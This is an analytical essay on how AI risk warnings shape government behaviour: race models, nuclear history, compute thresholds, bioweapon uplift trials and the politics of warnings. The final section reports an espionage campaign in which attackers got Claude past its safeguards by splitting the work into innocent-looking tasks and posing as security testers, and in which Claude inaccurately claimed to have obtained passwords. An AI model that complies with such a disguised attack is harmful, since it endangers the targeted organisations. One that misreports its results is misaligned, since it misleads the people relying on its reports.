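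Decisiveness is probably higher when a new technology is a version of an existing one, and when governments expect fast progress. In a briefing on AI capabilities, a chart showing steady progress may persuade a minister that every extra billion buys a predictable lead. If so, cutting corners on safety will look more worthwhile to her, even though the chart contains nothing about her rival. This is an inference from the theory, and no one has tested it on officials.

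In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness about capabilities helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also caution readers against changing their minds too much because of any single model, including their own. Other assumptions can reverse the results. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a wide gap between rivals lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Between bitter enemies, a report that one side is far behind could therefore be more dangerous than a report that the two are close.

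### When the news is that the technology is dangerous

In these races, every country is already competing and learns how strong its rival is. A safety researcher usually tells a minister instead that a disaster is more likely or worse than she thought. Whether this makes the minister more careful depends on whom she expects to cause the disaster.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. The paper predicts that a "warning shot", an AI disaster too small to threaten humanity, would change little on its own because the loser would still get almost nothing. But it would speed up the race if each side thought itself more likely than its rival to build the technology safely. Suppose a minister puts the chance of disaster at 10% if her own country wins and 30% if the rival does. In her view, winning lowers the risk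 by 20 percentage points, and that reduction matters more to her if the warning makes her think a disaster would be worse. If the rival's minister thinks the same about his own country, the warning gives both countries more reason to race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. When a state thinks catastrophe is likely enough, it does best to pause even if its rival carries on. When the perceived risk is lower, a race may be the only stable outcome, or both states may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat. A warning that raises a minister's estimate from 1% to 5% might therefore have no effect, while one that raises it to 50% might stop her country's programme. The paper uses a risk of 15%, based on surveys of experts, but the outcome depends on what governments believe the risk to be.

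The two papers disagree mainly about how much a state gains from its own restraint. Restraint achieves little if a careless rival will cause a disaster anyway, but if the state's own programme adds a large risk, stopping it is valuable whatever the rival does. A researcher who wants a warning to slow a government down should therefore give evidence about the safety of that government's own laboratories, not only about AI in general.

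Fear of disaster may make cooperation possible but not certain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival companies that can race or agree to slow down. In the model, no agreement can last if the risk is small compared with the gains from racing. If the risk is large enough, an agreement can last no matter how long the companies take to detect cheating. Even then, the companies may race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

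Rivals also have to believe the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that frightens its rival into slowing down gains an advantage, so the rival has reason to suspect exaggeration. The labs can also fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. They refuse to act until the risk looks extremely high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling evidence doesn't lead to joint action.

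Choosing the most alarming evidence to disclose can make this worse, because it undermines trust in anything the labs share. According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. The paper models companies, but a Chinese official would have similar grounds to doubt an American lab that said advanced AI was too dangerous to build quickly. Verification also creates a dilemma for governments, because a rival that can nearly repeat a dangerous-capability test is probably close in capability. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race is most dangerous when the rivals are close.

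### Szilárd and the atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd is often cited as an expert whose fear of a weapon helped to create it. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) tells his story as a caution to AI researchers. Szilárd conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and he came to believe that Hitler might get an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilárd had drafted to President Franklin Roosevelt. The American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, took 0.4% of national income in its peak year.

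Germany considered a crash programme but decided against it in June 1942. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Belfield therefore concludes that the main effect of the scientists' advocacy was to bring nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by a decade.

Historical accounts suggest a looser connection between Einstein's letter and the bomb. Szilárd and his friends first approached Einstein to keep Germany from getting uranium from the Belgian Congo, according to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020). They chose him because he knew the Queen of Belgium. The government also had notice before the letter. In March 1939, George Pegram of Columbia University arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to meet the Navy, which asked only for updates, according to Atomic Archive's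 *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

*Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) opened with the prospect that uranium would soon become an important source of energy. Roosevelt took more than two months to meet the man who brought the letter, and then set up a committee. OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, describes the funding that followed as modest. Roosevelt approved a full atomic programme only in October 1941, after a British committee had also pressed the Americans to act.

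The Nuclear Museum still calls the letter vital, and the history site Not Even Past credits it with starting the steps that led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, warns against changing one variable in the past and claiming to know what would have followed. His point also applies to Belfield's decade. The letter probably helped, but the two years of slow work that followed make it hard to say that a single briefing started the race.

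Even a careful check in 1939 could not have revealed a decision Germany made in 1942. Belfield concedes that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew, and a commenter on his post argues that the chance of a Nazi monopoly justified the project. On that view, the letter was not premature disclosure, even if the bomb left the world worse off.

Szilárd had also consulted two fellow physicists, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner. Time reports that they helped him write the letter, and OSTI's *Einstein Letter* describes both as sharing his fear that Germany might win. Peers who share a mistaken belief tend to confirm it, so although Teller and Wigner could check Szilárd's physics, they were poorly placed to question his assumption about Germany.

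The scientists had a better chance to correct the mistake later. In autumn 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and left the Manhattan Project. No other scientist left for that reason, although another commenter on Belfield's post notes that the rest could have learned the same thing. Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail. A researcher who tells a government that a rival is racing should therefore plan to go back to officials when the evidence changes, because people working on a large project have many reasons not to look for such evidence.

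### Ellsberg and the missile gap

While the scientists had overestimated a real German effort, American analysts in the late 1950s feared weapons that largely did not exist. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND, a think tank that advised the Air Force, read secret estimates that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers before they took off. In November 1957 the Gaither Report, by a panel of government advisers, also warned the president of a "missile gap".

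Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four missiles, while the United States had about 40. Belfield thinks the false alarm brought the American build-up forward by around five years. Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had worked conscientiously on the wrong problem and made the world less safe.

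Belfield relies mostly on Ellsberg's memoir, and Ellsberg, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, may be too hard on his younger self. Emery-Xu and colleagues tell much the same story and also take the early estimates from the memoir, but they cite a separate source for the 1961 missile count. In their terms, each side knew only its own strength. If both had known the true numbers, the United States would have known that the Soviets were far behind and would have had less reason to hurry.

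The launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 had the opposite effect. The Soviets showed openly that they were slightly ahead in a close contest, and the United States sped up its delayed satellite project and launched its own satellite four months later. This fits the theory's prediction that accurate information intensifies a race between close rivals but calms one between distant rivals, as it could have done in the missile race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the fit is not an independent test of it.

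Correct information did not guarantee restraint either. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, although its own analysts had found four years earlier that it had more than the Soviet Union. Belfield agrees that stopping a crash programme is probably harder than not starting one.

Belfield's critics object that he chose two cases that suit his argument. Governments also underestimate rivals. American analysts expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and had not tried to measure whether governments overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them.

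More basically, these cases are poor evidence that warnings backfire, because Szilárd and the missile analysts wanted their government to build weapons, and it did. Another commenter on Belfield's post offers a closer parallel, saying that Western writing about the horrors of germ warfare, and the need to ban it, led Japan to start its own programme before the Second World War. The commenter gives no source, so a historian would need to check the claim before it could be used as evidence.

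### Whether one more warning about AI matters

Most large governments already know that AI is powerful. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", though the paper argues that the contest with China is not a race and would not be worth running if it were. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

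An official who already thinks this way learns little from another general warning, so the warning is less likely to start a race or to stop one. But officials can pay more or less attention, and news of a specific ability can still change what a government does. The Treasury's interest in using Mythos on its own software was sensible, but an agency with other duties could want to use the same model for attacks.

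*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no concrete evidence or experience of it. This may lead states to neglect the danger of AI that escapes human control. It may also make preventive war less likely, because a state won't attack a rival's project to stop something it doesn't believe in. A researcher who convinced rival governments that superintelligence was near could therefore reduce the danger of losing control of AI but increase the danger of preventive war.

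Safety proposals sometimes include measures that would also help a country race. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes 23 policy ideas from the think tank IFP for a time when AI does much of the work of AI research. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments respond. IFP's ideas include more transparency, technology to verify agreements, and preparation for international cooperation. They also include extending the American lead so that the country has more time to manage the risks. This may be good advice if the government uses the time for safety. But an official who only wants to race can adopt that idea, ignore the others, and cite a safety proposal in support.

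A state that enters the race does not always make it more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that cautious public entry can improve welfare in some circumstances. A government project might be an improvement if it took more care than the companies it displaced, but probably not if it added another hurried competitor. A critic who shows that a briefing led to a state programme would still have to show which kind it was.

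Warnings can also lead to cooperation. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News. Officials who see AI only as a prize have little reason to share news of accidents, so the agreement suggests that both governments had become concerned about the danger. But it came alongside talks on trade and military matters, and in the same month as Bessent's remarks, so it is weak evidence that any particular warning worked or that either side intends to slow down.

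*Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Clark also summarises, helps explain why talks might matter. It models two companies that would both be ruined by a disaster. When neither trusts the other to be rational, they race until disaster comes. With moderate trust they may stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust two rational companies are very unlikely to race for ever. Better monitoring usually helps them stop, but when trust is moderate it can do harm at first, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If governments behave similarly, a warning will do more good when they can already talk and check what each other is doing.

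Nobody appears to have documented a case in which an AI safety publication moved a government towards racing. Showing this would require memos or testimony in which officials cited the publication as a reason for a new programme, and some indication that they would not have started it anyway. Until someone finds such records, the claim is a conjecture, though a plausible one, because officials act on news of new capabilities and already fear falling behind. The formal models don't estimate how often warnings have this effect, and the best-known historical cases involve experts who asked for the weapons.

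Researchers can still reduce the risk with little effort. In both historical cases the mistaken belief was about the rival, so a team that has tested only its own model should not speculate to a minister about what China has. If her own country's laboratories have no reliable way to control the system, the team can also tell her so plainly. A minister who thinks her side would build it safely may take a warning about disaster as a reason to build it first.

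## How early findings become rules that are hard to change

Governments often respond to a warning about AI with a rule. Suppose a research group finds that the few models able to help with cyberattacks all took more than a certain amount of computing power to train. A legislator needs a clear line between the models her bill covers and the rest, so she uses that amount. After the bill passes, an agency hires staff to police the line, companies plan their products around it, and legislators elsewhere copy it. Two years later the researchers find that much smaller models can do the same thing. They can publish a correction in a week, but changing the law takes a new majority, or at least an official with the power and the time to act. By then some companies and agencies will prefer the rule they know. (Carrick Flynn had this kind of path dependence in mind when he urged researchers to wait.)

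An early finding can also determine which danger a law covers. If legislators first hear about AI-assisted bioweapons, they may define dangerous models as those that help people make such weapons, and regulators will then hire biologists and look for little else.

A rule based on provisional evidence can be imperfect without being bad, as long as it does some good and can practically be corrected. A bad rule does more harm than having no rule would, or prevents a better one. If a company has to notify the government of a large new model that turns out to be harmless, it has only done some unnecessary paperwork, and officials can change the threshold later. A ban on releasing such models would do far more harm if the threshold were wrong. A researcher who gives officials a threshold therefore needs to know what will happen to the models above it and who will be able to change it.

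### How computing power became a legal test

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take about 1,000 chips running for a year, and 10²⁶ would take about 10,000.

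The case for using compute comes from scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and the model's prediction errors. More compute usually means fewer errors, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. Compute is also convenient for regulators because a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a cloud provider can confirm it without learning how the model works.

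Governments adopted compute thresholds while the research was still thin. Heim and Koessler call the literature scarce and cite four papers that suggest such thresholds, two of which came out after the first major policy to use one. One of those two, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes many of its policy mechanisms as sketches, "not fully fledged policy proposals". It also says that better hardware and software are likely to make many of them less effective over time.

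President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold was a placeholder until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, as the order instructed. The European Union chose a threshold of 10²⁵ for its AI Act. At the time, the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, fast enough to cover the gap between the two figures in about 20 months. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that neither policy explains why its threshold is not higher or lower.

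| Rule | Figure | Main duties above it | Who can change the figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Notify the government, report on security, share the results of safety tests | The Commerce Department or the president | President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026 |
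| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report serious incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework | The state legislature | The law took effect in January 2026 |

The American figure, 10²⁶, stayed in use after the order ended, though a president could cancel the order itself in a day. It also appeared in the AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule of January 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), and then in California's law. California's legislators could have picked another number, but companies and their lawyers already knew this one, and the placeholder became part of a state statute.

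Other duties can come to depend on a threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes how SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have made data centres check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Changing which models the bill covered would also have changed data centres' duties. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might use training compute as a sign of risk even under laws that don't mention it.

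### A poor measure of risk or a useful first filter

Hooker calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM, an older model with more than 20 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Researchers have also been poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can say where a threshold should go. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already occur in models far below either threshold.

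Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, the AI company behind Aya 23. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents her case to policymakers. A company that competes by offering smaller models stands to benefit from the claim that size matters less than regulators think, although this doesn't make the claim wrong.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but they say Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should only pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of what a model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs. A government may require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as it can remove them if they prove unnecessary. They find that the US order and the EU Act mostly use thresholds this way.

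This answers part of Hooker's critique. If a threshold only triggers tests, the developer of a harmless large model loses some time, and the tests produce evidence for a better rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that restrictions on deploying a model need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials can adapt, while a duty to register has little downside. It adds that compute may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well. However, a threshold still misses dangerous models that fall below it. Heim and Koessler also concede that the right level is very uncertain, so Hooker's complaint that nobody justified the figures still stands.

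How to count a model's training compute is also uncertain. The EU Act's preamble suggests including compute used to improve a model after its main training run, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. Later training usually adds about 1%, but in one of the largest cases they know of it added about 14%. If a company used 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations on the main run and 14% more afterwards, its model would exceed the EU threshold only if the later training counted. Hooker warns that companies can exploit such gaps.

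She proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentile of each year's models, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. This would keep regulators from applying a 2023 threshold to 2030 models. But a percentile always covers the same share of models, even in a year when all of them are harmless or nearly all are dangerous. The index would depend on tests that regulators can't run before a model exists.

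### When capability stops tracking training compute

Since 2024, AI capabilities have come to depend less on training compute alone. Developers can improve a finished model with further training, give it tools, or let it use more computation on each answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the low end, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU threshold, could perform like an unimproved model at the threshold.

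*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers the computation a model uses to answer questions. If a model below a training-computation threshold can match those above it by using more computation to answer, the threshold misses models as capable as the ones it covers. But extra computation helps only up to a point. An old model such as GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times as much without years of further research on how to use it. Regulators could also count the computation used in answering, but a model's legal status would then depend on how each customer used it.

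*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can be similarly capable and still fall below the threshold. But distillation requires a larger model, so a regulator who tests that model may learn something about the smaller ones before anyone makes them.

The same thresholds also cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. A small agency that planned to examine five models closely could not examine 165 as closely, and many developers would face duties meant for a few rich companies.

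A fixed compute threshold can become too high and too low at the same time. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because a dangerous model needs less compute than before, but the growing number of harmless models above it is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler say the right direction is not obvious and also depends on how many attackers there are and how well society can withstand them. Officials therefore can't leave the choice to an automatic formula based on compute alone.

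Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by pointing out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. A threshold can help a regulator find the first model with a dangerous ability, even if it misses the small models that acquire the same ability a year later. The regulator would need another rule for those.

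### Europe's power to revise its figure

The AI Act provides several ways to correct its threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, its term for the most serious large-scale dangers. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a company can contest this when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model lacks such capabilities or that it has them but poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. And it can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

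The Commission has been slow to use this last power. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission's own guidelines that month called compute an imperfect proxy. In October, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular reviews in a study for the Commission's research centre. (Heim was one of the authors.)

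The review was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in the same note, the Commission gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which officials would need in order to judge models by something other than compute. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross it in the coming months.

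The EU was able to amend its AI law, so that does not explain the delay. In May 2026, less than two years after the Act's publication, Parliament and the member states adopted a package of changes, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late. It did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of this wider reform because it could change the figure on its own. The simplicity of that procedure may have made revision seem less urgent.

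The Act's vague idea of systemic risk may also make the threshold hard to change. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the law builds uncertainty about general-purpose models into the legal system instead of resolving it. If officials haven't settled which danger the threshold is supposed to track, they will struggle to agree that it is wrong. Changing the rule also upsets companies that have planned around it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, considers the thresholds a significant departure from the principle that laws should not favour particular technologies, and a summary of its work mentions a risk of locking in certain business models.

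The European threshold can be changed, and the case doesn't show that having no rule would have been better. The figure has given the Commission a list of models to examine, and the Act lets it examine others. But the power to revise a rule is of limited use without a deadline for using it. Researchers who recommend a number could ask for a review date in the same briefing, while officials still have reason to listen.

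### Early warnings about biological weapons

Early findings in biology alerted officials to a threat before anyone had measured it well. In June 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT described a class in which students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and outlined ways to obtain them. But no other group did the exercise with only a search engine, so the class couldn't show uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use.

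Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned a Senate subcommittee the next month that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He said chatbots could already supply some steps that people could not find with a search engine, though incompletely and unreliably. This was at least a claim about uplift, but Anthropic published few details that outsiders could use to check it.

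The executive order of October 2023 addressed the same fear. Its definition of dangerous models included those that made it substantially easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. It also set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general figure, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The order cites no studies, so it is unclear from the text whether either warning influenced it. The lower threshold would also have done little about chatbots, the subject of both warnings, because it covered only specialised biology models.

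Researchers at RAND and OpenAI made the missing comparison in early 2024, testing people who had a chatbot and the internet against people who had only the internet. Neither team found a statistically significant advantage for the chatbot group. But they assessed written plans and answers, and a person with a good written plan may still fail in a laboratory.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other half could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biological requests. Participants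 worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI hurt people's chances. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

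Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This fits the researchers' explanation that novices need to see how to handle cells and equipment, and often can't tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, errors a trained biologist might have noticed.

The trial can't rule out substantial uplift, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the low rate they found, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their prediction that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely is still within the trial's confidence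 interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Nor did the trial test everything an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they did not have to combine the steps into one project. This left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. On the other hand, the trial says little about trained biologists or well-funded groups, who could make better use of AI. Companies have also released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but no authority over the design.)

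Companies had already acted without waiting for such a trial. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies could loosen or tighten their safeguards as evidence came in, much faster than a legislature could change a law. But companies can also loosen safeguards for commercial reasons.

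Whether the 2023 warnings were wrong depends on what they claimed. A legislator who concluded from the MIT exercise that chatbots already enabled novices to start a pandemic went well beyond the evidence, and the later trials make that conclusion look even less likely. Amodei's forecast concerned models two to three years away, so the trial tested it only at the start of that period, and only for novices. The forecast may prove right for people with more training even if it was too early for undergraduates.

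A warning can be justified before there is proof if the possible harm is large and the proposed response is easy to reverse. That reasoning supports reporting duties and funding for trials much more strongly than it supports a permanent ban on publishing models. It also doesn't excuse an MIT class for leaving out a comparison with a search engine, which would have taken little extra work. Officials could have learned in 2023 that nobody had yet measured uplift and still decided to prepare for it.

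### Whether rules against lesser harms crowd out better ones

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, worries about rules that reduce the harms they target but leave the greatest danger untouched. In *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, he describes campaigners who believe AI could cause human extinction but ask legislators to address bioweapons or jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. In his scenario, legislators agree and restrict AI companies. One company spends two billion dollars on preventing jailbreaks, another removes dangerous biology from its training data, and both go on to build more powerful models. Humanity still loses control of AI a little later, even though the law did what it promised.

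The campaigners would then have to return and ask for a different law. Samin expects legislators to be less receptive by then. They may have moved on to other subjects, or feel misled when they learn that extinction was the real concern. Some may have accepted a delay in AI's economic benefits on the understanding that it would end once models stopped helping bioterrorists, and would now hear that it has to continue for an unrelated reason. Samin therefore urges campaigners to explain the danger of extinction openly from the start, and expects policymakers to understand it.

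Several people replied that imperfect rules build the capacity to make better ones. One commenter argued that campaigners who work on near-term policy gain experience and contacts they will need later, and can mention extinction as well. Another wanted legislators to get used to treating AI as an unsafe industry, so that they would respond more coherently to a serious accident. A third compared early rules to experiments whose results can inform more complex ones.

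The second commenter also gave a numerical argument, which assumes an 80% chance that AI will advance slowly enough for accidents to warn people and a 20% chance that it will advance too fast. If gradual regulation has a 50% chance of working in the slow case and none in the fast one, its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A campaign for drastic measures with a 5% chance of working in either case has only a 5% chance overall. With these success rates, gradual regulation is better as long as the slow case is more than 10% likely.

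The numbers are only illustrations, and the calculation treats the two strategies as independent, so it leaves out Samin's main concern that a weak law now will reduce the chance of a strong one later. He also doubted that accidents alone would help much, because governments might treat powerful AI like a gun that also produces money, keeping it from criminals while investing in it themselves.

Samin softened his position in a later comment, after talking to people who work in policy. He thought it might be fine to raise other risks to get a meeting and then talk about extinction too. The policy workers also confirmed several of his fears about approaching officials without experienced help, and told him that some of the mistakes he had imagined had already happened. He has since added a note that the post and the comment don't fully represent his views, but he doesn't say what he now believes.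 His change of mind is a reason not to cite the post as his current position, but it doesn't refute the original argument.

European experience gives some support to Samin's critics. The AI Act began in 2021 as a proposal about the uses of AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices. Companies can now show that they comply with it by following a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. The code lists loss of human control, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. A law with other aims therefore became a way to address the danger that worries Samin most. But he wanted a ban on unsafe superintelligence, which goes much further than requiring developers to assess the danger, and a legislator could cite the code as proof that the problem is already under control.

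## How warnings are used in politics and lose credibility

Suppose a university team finds that a freely downloadable AI model helps amateurs write malicious code, and recommends that developers test such models before release. A senator who wants to ban all downloadable models quotes the finding in a speech and leaves out the recommendation. A company that sells access to its own model quotes it too, because a ban would remove cheaper competitors. Both understand the finding, but they use it to support a policy the team opposes.

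The team could also lose credibility without anyone misusing its work. If it tells a committee three years in a row that a major attack is close, and none comes, the members may ignore a fourth warning even if it is based on much better evidence. The two problems can make each other worse, since officials who remember the senator's exaggeration may blame the researchers for it.

Opponents of regulation use research selectively as well. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sought to reassure a House of Lords committee about open models by saying that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, the difficulty of seeing how AI models reach their conclusions. Researchers at the time could explain only small parts of what a large model does, so a committee member who trusted the firm would have underestimated the need for testing.

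### Why a company's warning looks like marketing

A company that calls its model dangerous also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. It may benefit from the rules it asks for, too. If a law required safety tests that cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The tests might still be worth having, but an official has good reason to ask who proposed them.

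Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said some of the companies' messages could be "PR and marketing" as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Vice President JD Vance found it odd that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them. He compared this to "a Trojan horse", according to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*.

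These suspicions are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show that a warning is false. Warnings can also hurt the people who give them. A company that convinces a government its model is dangerous risks an order like the one that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models in June 2026. People who play down the danger may have interests too, such as a share in the industry's profits or a wish to keep the stock market rising.

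### Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm test defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

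Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded on X that AI would "destroy us" unless Congress immediately made regulation a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was being played by people who wanted to use dubious studies to regulate open models out of existence. Meta had released open models, so it also had a stake in the argument. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify.

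Murphy went further than the report. Anthropic used the case mainly to argue for better safeguards, more sharing of threat information, and more use of AI in defence. Anthropic sells AI that can be used for defence, so the last recommendation did not help its credibility with critics. The company has supported some AI regulation, so Murphy was not using the report against its wishes. But one espionage campaign with a few successful intrusions is weak evidence that AI will destroy humanity.

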